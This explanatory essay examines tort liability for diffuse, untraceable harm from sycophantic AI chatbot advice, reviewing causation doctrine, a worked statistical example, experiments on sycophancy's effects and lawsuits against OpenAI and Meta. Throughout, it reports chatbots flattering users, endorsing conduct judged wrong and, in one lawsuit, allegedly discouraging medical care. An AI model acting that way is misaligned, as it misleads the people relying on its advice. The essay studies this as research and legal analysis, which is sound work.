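# Liability for untraceable harm from sycophantic AI advice

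## What makes harm from biased advice hard to pin on anyone?

Liability for untraceable harm is a problem in tort law, the law under which people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused them a loss. It arises when a court can see that carelessness has hurt people, but nobody can show which people, or whose carelessness hurt a given person. Judges have met it in cases about asbestos, toxic chemicals and DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters. AI chatbots may now be creating a new version of the problem. People ask them whether to take a job, stop a treatment or buy a house. A chatbot that slightly favours the answer its user hopes for could make many of those decisions a little worse, yet the harm might not be detectable in any single decision.

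Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to bend its answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the facts support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) opens with an example in which a user tells Google's chatbot Gemini 3 Pro about a plan to write a paper on sycophantic AI and belief formation, and asks for an opinion. The chatbot replies that this is "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". That might be true, which is part of the difficulty, because a single flattering reply looks the same whether or not the idea deserved it. The bias shows up only when someone varies the question. According to Batista and Griffiths, if a user asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter, it will probably agree both times.

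Training a chatbot on human approval can make it sycophantic. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the chatbot to score well with that second model. If people favour answers that agree with them, the second model can learn a rule of thumb that agreement is good, and the tuning then amplifies it, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains. This training is probably not the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three openly published models at each stage of training and found that, before any training on preferences, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Yang and colleagues put more of the blame on the material that developers select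 for the earlier stages, which would make sycophancy depend more on the developer's choices than on the public's taste.

Flagrant cases of sycophancy get noticed. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported financial losses, medical harm, emotional dependence and delusions. But such reports depend on a person who can describe what happened. Diffuse harm is spread over many people or decisions and is visible only in the total, so no one person can give such an account.

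### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who loses money through another's carelessness would ordinarily sue in negligence. Whether biased AI advice counts as a legal wrong is a separate question, and this paragraph assumes that it does. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and how large the loss was. *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction in Massachusetts, requires the claimant's points to be "more likely true than not true". Lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and US courts call it the preponderance of the evidence. Under the but-for test for causation, jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. If it would have, the claim fails.

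The Canadian case *Clements v. Clements* (2012) shows how much can depend on proving but-for causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's negligence. Mr Clements was riding a motorcycle in wet weather with his wife as a passenger. The bike was about 100 pounds overloaded, and he accelerated to at least 120 km/h in a 100 km/h zone. A nail he didn't know about fell out of the rear tyre, which deflated, and Mrs Clements suffered a severe brain injury in the crash. Nobody disputed that he had ridden carelessly, but his expert witness testified that the puncture would have caused the crash even if he had ridden carefully. The trial judge rejected that evidence but found that the limits of accident reconstruction kept Mrs Clements from proving but-for causation, and held her husband liable on a looser test. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ordered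 a new trial because the judge should have applied the but-for test.

Chief Justice McLachlin explained that negligence law corrects a harm between the person who caused it and the person who suffered it. A careless defendant is, in a phrase she took from an older English judgment, "not a wrongdoer at large", and owes compensation only for damage he actually caused. A judge may use common sense to infer causation from the circumstances, and she held that the trial judge was wrong to insist on scientific reconstruction. But the defendant may then answer with evidence that the loss would have happened anyway.

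The but-for test is lenient in that the negligence need not be the only cause of the injury, or even the main one. But it is also harsh, because once a court accepts a fact on the balance of probabilities, it treats the fact as certain for practical purposes (Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie, *Causality and Association*, 2007). Under the ordinary rule, a claimant whose case is 51% likely to be true therefore recovers everything, while one whose case is 49% likely recovers nothing.

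Cases about toxic substances involve two causal questions. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a given kind of harm at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deals with general causation. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) stresses that a claimant needs both. The difficulty begins with moving from the group to the individual. Mengersen and colleagues consider this step central to the difference between science and law, because epidemiologists study what happens to a population while a judge must decide about one person.

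General causation could be easier to prove for a chatbot than for a solvent, although specific causation is no easier. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison, so apart from some drug trials, epidemiologists have to observe exposures that already occur, as the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) notes. A software company, by contrast, can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare the outcomes.

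### Three gaps in proof

Proof of specific causation can break down in three different places, and a legal rule that bridges one gap may do nothing for another.

The source of harm is unknown when one of several wrongdoers harmed the claimant, but the claimant cannot show which one. In *Cook v. Lewis*, a 1951 Canadian case that McLachlin discusses in *Clements*, two hunters fired at virtually the same moment and one of the shots hit another man. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired that shot, so the claimant could show only a 50% probability against either of them, and he needed more than 50%. On a strict but-for test, neither hunter would be liable, although one of them certainly fired the shot. The court held both liable.

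In an *unknown victim* case, we know who did wrong but not whom they harmed. Suppose a café serves badly stored chicken while a stomach bug is going round. Sixty of its customers would have fallen ill anyway, but a hundred do. The café made forty people ill, but nobody took samples, so nobody can say which forty. In *Clements*, McLachlin described a mass-exposure case like this, in which statistics establish that the defendant injured some members of a group "but it is impossible to know which ones". She did not decide how the law should treat such cases.

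Harm is hard to pin on anyone when several things push towards one outcome and nobody can say what would have happened without a particular one of them. Some cases of shared causation are easy. In *Environment Agency v Ellis*, an English judgment of 2008, Lord Justice May called it a commonplace that a passenger can recover in full from either driver when the negligence of both contributed to a collision. Usually neither driver's mistake would have caused the crash alone, so each passes the but-for test. Cases are harder when no single influence was necessary. If a man resigns from a good job on the advice of his brother, two friends and a self-help book, any three of them might well have been enough.

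Courts have not settled on one test for causation when harm has several causes. The highest court of Massachusetts adopted the but-for test for such cases in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), but kept an exception for toxic exposure (Creedon and Gazda, *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, 2021). In England, the Court of Appeal set the conventional test aside in insurance claims over Covid closures. According to a note by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2024), the court required only that disease at the insured premises be one of several causes of the closure. But the judges based this on what the parties to an insurance contract could have intended, and someone suing a chatbot's maker in negligence has no such contract to rely on.

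Biased AI advice can show all three gaps. A user who asked three chatbots the same question and kept no record may be unable to say which reply changed their decision. A company whose chatbot gives biased advice has victims among its users, but no one knows who they are. Contributions accumulate even within one conversation, where dozens of replies may each add a little to the confidence that the user, their family and a few websites had already supplied. In Batista and Griffiths's model of this process, a user who treats each agreeable reply as new evidence grows surer of their initial belief without getting closer to the truth.

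Unlike bad chicken, sycophancy pushes people toward what they were already inclined to do. A user who lost money on a decision probably favoured it before asking anyone, so "they would have done it anyway" is a plausible defence in almost every individual case, and it may be correct in most of them.

### An example with 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people ask the same chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's business. If its advice were unbiased, 20,000 of them would choose badly. Because its advice is biased, 23,000 do. Each bad choice costs $10,000, so the bias adds 3,000 losses totaling $30 million.

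A statistical comparison can show almost beyond doubt that there are extra losses. If the company had also given an unbiased version to a second group of 100,000 users, drawn at random from the same pool, and 20,000 of them had chosen badly, the gap between the two groups would be 3,000 bad choices. That is more than sixteen times the roughly 180 by which chance would typically shift the gap, so chance would not be a reasonable explanation. Georgetown Law wants AI companies to answer, among other questions, whether they have run comparisons of this kind.

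Even if one of the 23,000 sues and proves duty, breach and her $10,000 loss, she still has to show that the bias caused that loss. The comparison proves general causation, because it shows that the bias causes bad choices, but 20,000 of the 23,000 would have lost the money with an unbiased adviser. The chance that the bias made the difference in her case is therefore 3,000 in 23,000, or about 13%, and she needs more than 50%. She can't rely on common-sense inference either, because the company can use the same comparison to reply that 20,000 people lose money on this choice whatever the chatbot tells them.

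So she loses, and so does every other claimant on the same evidence, including the 3,000 whom the bias did harm. Each judgment is the one most likely to be right in that case, but 3,000 of them are certain to be wrong, and the company pays nothing towards the $30 million.

The result depends on there being no evidence that distinguishes one claimant from another. A saved conversation showing that a user was about to walk away until the chatbot changed her mind would be such evidence, and could raise the probability that the advice caused her harm well above 13%.

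It also depends on the simplifying assumption that no user who would have chosen badly with the unbiased adviser chooses well with the biased one. But sometimes the user's hunch is right and the chatbot's first answer is wrong, and then agreeing with the user helps. Researchers call this progressive sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues leave it out of their main measure because it is not clearly an error. It is not rare in tests. In one set of medical and mathematical questions that Batista and Griffiths cite, models showed sycophancy in 58.2% of cases but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

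If the bias does rescue some people, the 3,000 is a net figure and the number of victims is larger. Suppose it ruined 5,000 decisions and saved 2,000. The totals would still be 20,000 and 23,000, but 5,000 people would have a grievance, and the chance that a given loser was one of them would rise to about 22%. For an average claimant's chance to exceed 50%, the bias would have to ruin more than 11,500 decisions and save more than 8,500. That seems far-fetched for a modest lean in one direction, though it is consistent with the two totals.

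## Does sycophantic advice make decisions worse?

The example with 100,000 users assumed that sycophancy causes extra bad choices. Whether it does depends partly on what the chatbot is compared with. Researchers who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one have mostly found that the sycophantic one makes people more confident and sometimes less accurate. But in an experiment covering 30 kinds of decision, people who consulted an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot were more accurate than those who got no advice.

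### Compared with another chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with their users. Eleven models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

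Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this support affects the person who receives it. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. Those who read the endorsement felt 62% more "in the right" in one experiment and 43% more in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot for eight turns. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. Participants' sense of being in the right was 25% higher, or about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower, or about half a point.

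The live-chat figures are probably the better guide to ordinary use, since these participants knew the details of their own disputes and could argue back. But it is harder to tell whether those figures show harm. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already decided against the participant's side, so feeling more in the right was arguably a mistake. Nobody had judged the real disputes, and some of the participants were presumably in the right.

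The comparison also lacks a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed the user's actions and the other one disapproved of them, so a one-point gap could arise because the sycophantic chatbot raised people's ratings by a point or because the critical one lowered them by a point. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, made by having a second model strip approving phrases out of the first model's replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, users who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users who talked to the neutral one. So the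 critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study may have produced a good part of the gap they found, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, many about unwise choices such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Users of the sycophantic version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral version did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal question to the chatbot as to friends and family, who might have corrected its advice. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference too small for any single user to notice or trace to a chatbot. They did not spend less time with other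 people, and they scored no lower on intellectual humility.

None of these outcomes shows whether people got anything wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) measured performance directly. In the study, 24 students each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with help from a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with help from a chatbot that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and about 5% with the agreeable one, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In interviews, 71% described no difference between the two chatbots.

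That is a very large effect, but a separate model with access to the solutions had identified the student's misunderstandings for both chatbots. Few advisers have that advantage. An ordinary frank chatbot would have to find the mistakes itself, so it would presumably help less.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that sycophancy made a chatbot much less accurate under pressure but had no comparable effect on people using it for everyday tasks. The study tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one instructed to be objective to one instructed to agree almost regardless of the facts. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the unmodified model 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet 200 people who each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions changed their opinions about equally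 often whichever version they used. Another 198 people used the chatbot for feedback on two emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not detectably differ between versions.

These tasks left little room for harm, because there is no correct opinion on the four-day week and it's hard to make a serious mistake in an email complaining that a shop sent the wrong headphones. Each version also had only about 50 users per study, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. However, people who discussed policy with the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than users of the unmodified model.

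### Compared with unbiased evidence

A chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths showed this with a game in which 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, players stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose these sequences. If a player guessed "numbers that go up by two", for example, a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the rule, but only the second shows the player that the guess is too narrow.

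| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. Players who received random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot.

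Biased examples raise confidence because people misjudge where the examples came from. Suppose a player is deciding between two rules, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". Using numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the first rule, while 125,000 fit the second. A sequence drawn at random from those 125,000 would have less than a 1 in 2,600 chance of going up by two. A perfectly logical player who saw 8-10-12 and believed it was drawn at random would therefore become almost certain of the narrow rule. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because the player had just said "goes up by two", and it would have picked the same sequence whichever rule was true. The example is therefore not evidence for either rule, and neither is the next one, although each feels to the player like further confirmation.

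This argument assumes only that the player mistakenly believes the examples are independent of the guess. The player doesn't have to be vain or stubborn, and the chatbot doesn't have to flatter. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise the player's thinking but was given no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. That is twice the rate for the default chatbot, though with about a hundred players in each group, the difference could be chance.

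The experiment is limited as evidence of harm. Batista and Griffiths note that the game is abstract and the stakes are low. Random examples had a clearly statistically significant advantage over the default chatbot, but the advantage of contradicting examples was only just significant. No group played without a chatbot. In their model, users who see confirming examples are on average no less accurate than they would be with no evidence, so the harm to accuracy is that they don't learn what unbiased evidence would have taught them. But the extra confidence could matter a great deal to someone deciding how much of their savings to invest.

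### Compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied how talking to a chatbot affects people's choices. They gave about 1,500 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected what the participants earned. For each one, participants indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic version of it.

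The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favoured what the user was already leaning towards. If users took this at face value, those who leaned towards giving the stranger a lot should have given more, and those who leaned towards giving little should have given less.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people with opposite leanings closer together. Among people who decided alone, the average gap between opposite-leaning groups was about one standard deviation (the typical spread of choices in a task). The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of the estimates were too imprecise to mean much individually. Only one task showed even weak statistical evidence of people moving apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics,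 psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

Two groups can move closer together and both be wrong, so decision quality could be measured only on the seven tasks with a correct answer, including the tax estimate. On those tasks, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were modestly more accurate than people who had not, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also became more confident, and their greater accuracy justified some of that extra confidence.

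In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This version also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Adding sycophancy therefore removed most of the chatbot's effect on the gap, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

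To check whether their ordinary version of the chatbot was unusually frank, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version. Models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users mostly learned from the chatbot's information and allowed for its slant. Similarly, an employer who knows that nearly every reference is glowing can still learn from one by discounting ordinary praise and noticing a lukewarm phrase. On this account, flattery does little damage unless a chatbot flatters more than its users expect. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, which is some evidence for this explanation.

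Other experiments give some reason to doubt this explanation. Most of Bo and colleagues' students could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from a corrective one, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* also cites work by Noshin and colleagues in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy. People cannot easily correct for a bias they have not noticed, although they might discount a chatbot's praise out of habit without being able to say which of two chatbots praised more. A simpler possibility is that users made no correction, but the chatbot's information helped them more than its slant hurt them, since 38% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning.

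### Why the results can all be right

Suppose 100,000 people are deciding whether to put their savings into a friend's business, and 26,000 would choose badly with no adviser. As before, 20,000 would choose badly with an unbiased chatbot and 23,000 with a biased one. The biased chatbot therefore prevents 3,000 bad choices compared with no chatbot, but causes 3,000 compared with the unbiased one. If the company made the chatbot more sycophantic until 26,000 of its users chose badly, a comparison with no chatbot would show no effect, much as Conlon and Schwardmann reported no effect on the convergence of choices under their more sycophantic version.

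Their experiment therefore shows that a sycophantic chatbot can be better than nothing and that more sycophancy weakens its influence, but it doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. They did not test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so they could not measure how much the usual amount worsens decisions. Batista and Griffiths did compare an ordinary chatbot with unbiased evidence, but in a game where the chatbot could offer little except examples. A chatbot that also provides tax rates or the odds of a bet gives the user useful information even while it favors their view. Experiments can't determine which comparison a court should use, because that is a legal question.

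Feeling in the right, confidence, finding a rule, estimating a tax bill and enjoying one's friends' company are also different outcomes, and sycophancy could affect some of them without affecting others. A woman who was going to leave her job anyway may feel much surer about leaving after talking to a chatbot, but the chatbot hasn't changed her decision or caused her any loss.

The subject of the advice probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identities are involved, such as in politics and conflicts between groups. But the evidence on politics is mixed. By their account, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that standard chatbots did not affect attitudes to four divisive issues, while chatbots deliberately made sycophantic sometimes did.

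### Real decisions and real losses

People act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it.

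Following the advice did not leave them measurably better or worse off, as the two groups' well-being did not differ at the follow-up. But Luettgau and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's sycophancy, relied on people's own reports, and filtered out the few replies that looked harmful. Their overall measure of sycophancy in the conversations did not predict whether people followed the advice. Flattery, analyzed separately, did, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, and people who attract flattery may differ in other ways.

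Soh and colleagues had students, and then a larger national sample, reflect on their careers over four days, either by talking to a GPT-4o chatbot or by writing in an online journal. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which re-examines the trial, the people who talked to the chatbot ended up less committed to their plans than those who wrote in the journal. A simple theory of sycophancy would not predict this, because a chatbot that merely told people what they wanted to hear should have made them more committed. The trial did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, and whether the lower commitment was a harm depends on whether the plans were any good.

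There is some evidence that sycophancy changes people's choices as well as their feelings. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which sycophantic replies significantly shifted the choices people made with an AI's help, though not necessarily for the worse.

None of these researchers randomly varied sycophancy and then followed people's real decisions for long enough to measure their losses. The stakes in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were mostly a few dollars. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, with real dilemmas and three weeks of use, but the harm they found was a small drop in satisfaction. Nobody has published a figure for savings lost, treatment delayed or jobs given up because a chatbot was too agreeable.

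Part of the reason is that the experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad choices from 20% to 23%, researchers would need roughly 3,000 people in each group, all facing the same kind of decision. They would then have to wait to see whether businesses failed or illnesses got worse. An academic team would struggle to find 6,000 people who are about to invest in a friend's business. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find them in its own records, but it would still have to learn how their investments turned out.

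## When would bad advice from an AI system count as a legal wrong?

Suppose a company ran the experiment and found that its chatbot's bias had caused 3,000 extra bad investments. A court could still reject every claim without asking which investments those were. The special rules that judges developed for asbestos and similar cases relax only the proof of causation. A claimant must still show that the defendant did something wrong and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In *Clements*, nobody disputed that Mr Clements had ridden carelessly or that his wife had a brain injury. In a claim over a flattering chatbot, the company could dispute both that it did anything wrong and that the law compensates the loss.

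### Four lawsuits

The best-known suits over chatbot advice concern severe harm to a particular person. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to do it (Ayanian, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine v. OpenAI* (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October, whose lawyers expect them to join the same proceeding.

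Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He had spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. By his account, it told him to rest in a recliner and to see a professional only after another eight to ten episodes (Quartz, 2026). He then nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. His lawyers' statement, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, attributes his deepening reliance on the chatbot to its "sycophantic, authoritative tone" and its appeals to his faith.

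In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over decisions that Graciela Dela Torre made after consulting ChatGPT. Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer and signed away any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he refused. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT said yes, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*. She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the agreement, and dozens of court filings followed. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

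The fourth case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, is about social media, but it is the only one with a verdict. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026).

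Those appeals appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. The three cases against OpenAI also appeared to be pending, with no ruling on whether it is liable.

### Duty, and losses that the law may ignore

A company can be careless without being liable to the people it harms, because negligence law requires a duty of care. That duty is easiest to establish when a defendant's conduct physically injures someone. Product liability also typically involves physical injury or property damage, as Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan urges courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. His proposal suggests that courts do not already do this routinely.

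Most bad decisions leave people with less money, time or happiness. Someone who loses $10,000 investing in a friend's business has a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not result from damage to her body or property. US courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases. One reason is that financial losses spread. When the business fails, its suppliers, its landlord and the landlord's bank may lose money too.

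There is an exception for people whose trade is supplying information. An accountant who checks a company's books for a buyer, for example, can be liable for carelessly giving false information that the buyer reasonably relies on. But sycophantic advice may contain nothing false. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, the chatbot misled players with sequences that all fitted the rule. Advice may also be an opinion, such as "This is a promising plan", which is hard to prove false.

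Distress and poor personal choices are even harder to base a claim on. K.G.M. sued over depression and anxiety, which are recognised illnesses. A man who feels surer that he was right in a quarrel, and never apologises, may lose a friend, but a court would be unlikely to compensate him for that. Much of what the experiments measured, such as confidence or willingness to apologise, is therefore probably not a legal injury.

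Even where the injury is physical, the duty may depend on the role the chatbot has taken on. A doctor owes her patients a duty that a neighbour giving casual advice does not. OpenAI responded to Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. His lawyers reply that the company markets it as a resource for people seeking medical information.

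Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help a user whom a chatbot had in effect defrauded. It might not help the investor, because a slight tendency to agree is more like a friend's politeness than serious wrongdoing.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is flattery a defect?

If a chatbot is a product, a claimant may be able to rely on strict liability, which can make a maker liable for a defect even if it took all reasonable care. Courts do not apply this rule to services. They were wary of imposing it on professionals, including those who sell their services "for the guidance of others in their economic, financial ...", as the judge Roger Traynor put it in a phrase Sharkey quotes. People use chatbots for similar guidance. Sharkey thinks courts should drop the distinction between products and services and ask whether a technology exposes society to grave, widespread harm, a test under which AI would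 count as a product.

The main US decision on chatbots left open whether software is subject to strict product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that software could not be subject to that kind of liability. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Morrison Foerster titled its account *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. The parties settled before the court could resolve it. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive counts software as a product.

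For sycophancy, though, the product label may matter less than this dispute suggests. Strict liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch. Sycophancy is a matter of design, since every copy of the model has it. For design defects, Sharkey explains, most US courts use some form of "risk-utility" test, in which the jury weighs the design's good features against its bad ones. That is close to asking whether the designer acted reasonably. K.G.M. got to trial and won on negligence and failure to warn, without needing a finding that Instagram or YouTube was a product.

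A more demanding test requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the product's benefits and reduces its risks. Few courts have adopted it, but a sycophancy claimant would have some evidence to meet it. Naveed and Fain found that instructing a model to be objective was enough to make it more accurate under pressure. Most of the other models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. A company can't easily argue that a less sycophantic chatbot is impossible to build if its competitors already sell one.

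The alternative must also be better overall, and a chatbot that automatically contradicts its users would not be. According to Stanford Law School's article, disagreeing by default is just as defective as agreeing by default.

Adam Raine's parents rely on a different test: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. That test could work against plaintiffs in a sycophancy case. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right that users expect some flattery and allow for it, an ordinary amount is no worse than they expect.

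### Better than no advice

A design can be defective even if people are better off with it than without it. A life jacket with a weak strap saves more swimmers than no life jacket, but that is no defence if the maker could have fitted a stronger strap for a few cents. The legal baseline is usually the product or service the company should have supplied. So Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people were more accurate with a sycophantic chatbot than on their own would not by itself defeat a claim.

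In the savings example, if the company could reasonably have supplied the unbiased chatbot, the law would usually count the 3,000 bad choices added by the bias against it, even though people made 3,000 fewer bad choices with the biased chatbot than they would have made with no adviser.

However, the company only has to supply a reasonable adviser, and a perfectly unbiased one may be impossible to build. Suppose 21,500 people would still choose badly with the best chatbot the company could reasonably have offered. Then its wrongdoing accounts for only 1,500 of the 23,000 losses, and the chance that it made the difference to a given loser falls from about 13% to 6.5%. A claimant who proves a defect by pointing to a modestly better design therefore makes causation harder to prove.

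The baseline also depends on the legal theory. Nippon alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence. On that theory, the baseline is no legal advice, rather than franker advice. Stanford Law School's article accepts that drafting the motion would have broken the Illinois rule with or without flattery. In a failure-to-warn claim, the baseline is the same chatbot with a warning, so the claimant has to show that the warning would have made a difference.

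Some would object that useful advice with a bit of bias is not defective. Human advisers are biased too, and few people would want to sue a friend for being encouraging. Over-cautious chatbots would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer or a financial adviser. In the Nippon case, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice in courts", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. Ramakrishnan wants strong government regulation of AI, but he prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. A chatbot's agreement can be one of those benefits when the user is right and the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

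This is a good argument against making companies pay for every decision that turns out badly. It is weaker against a complaint about one design choice, because the chatbot would still be mostly as useful if the company changed that choice. The company would have to show that the flattery itself did some good, or that removing it would have made the advice worse in other ways. It might well succeed if the chatbot leaned only slightly toward flattery.

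The evidence on this would come largely from companies' own tests, and Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about how liability affects testing. Sharkey expects it to force companies to find out how their products behave after release. Ramakrishnan worries that it discourages them from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A company that compared a biased chatbot with an unbiased one would produce the best evidence against itself. But a company would find it harder to plead ignorance once a rival had run the same comparison.

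### Speech and platform immunity

In the United States, two defences could defeat a claim no matter how poorly the AI system was designed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech.

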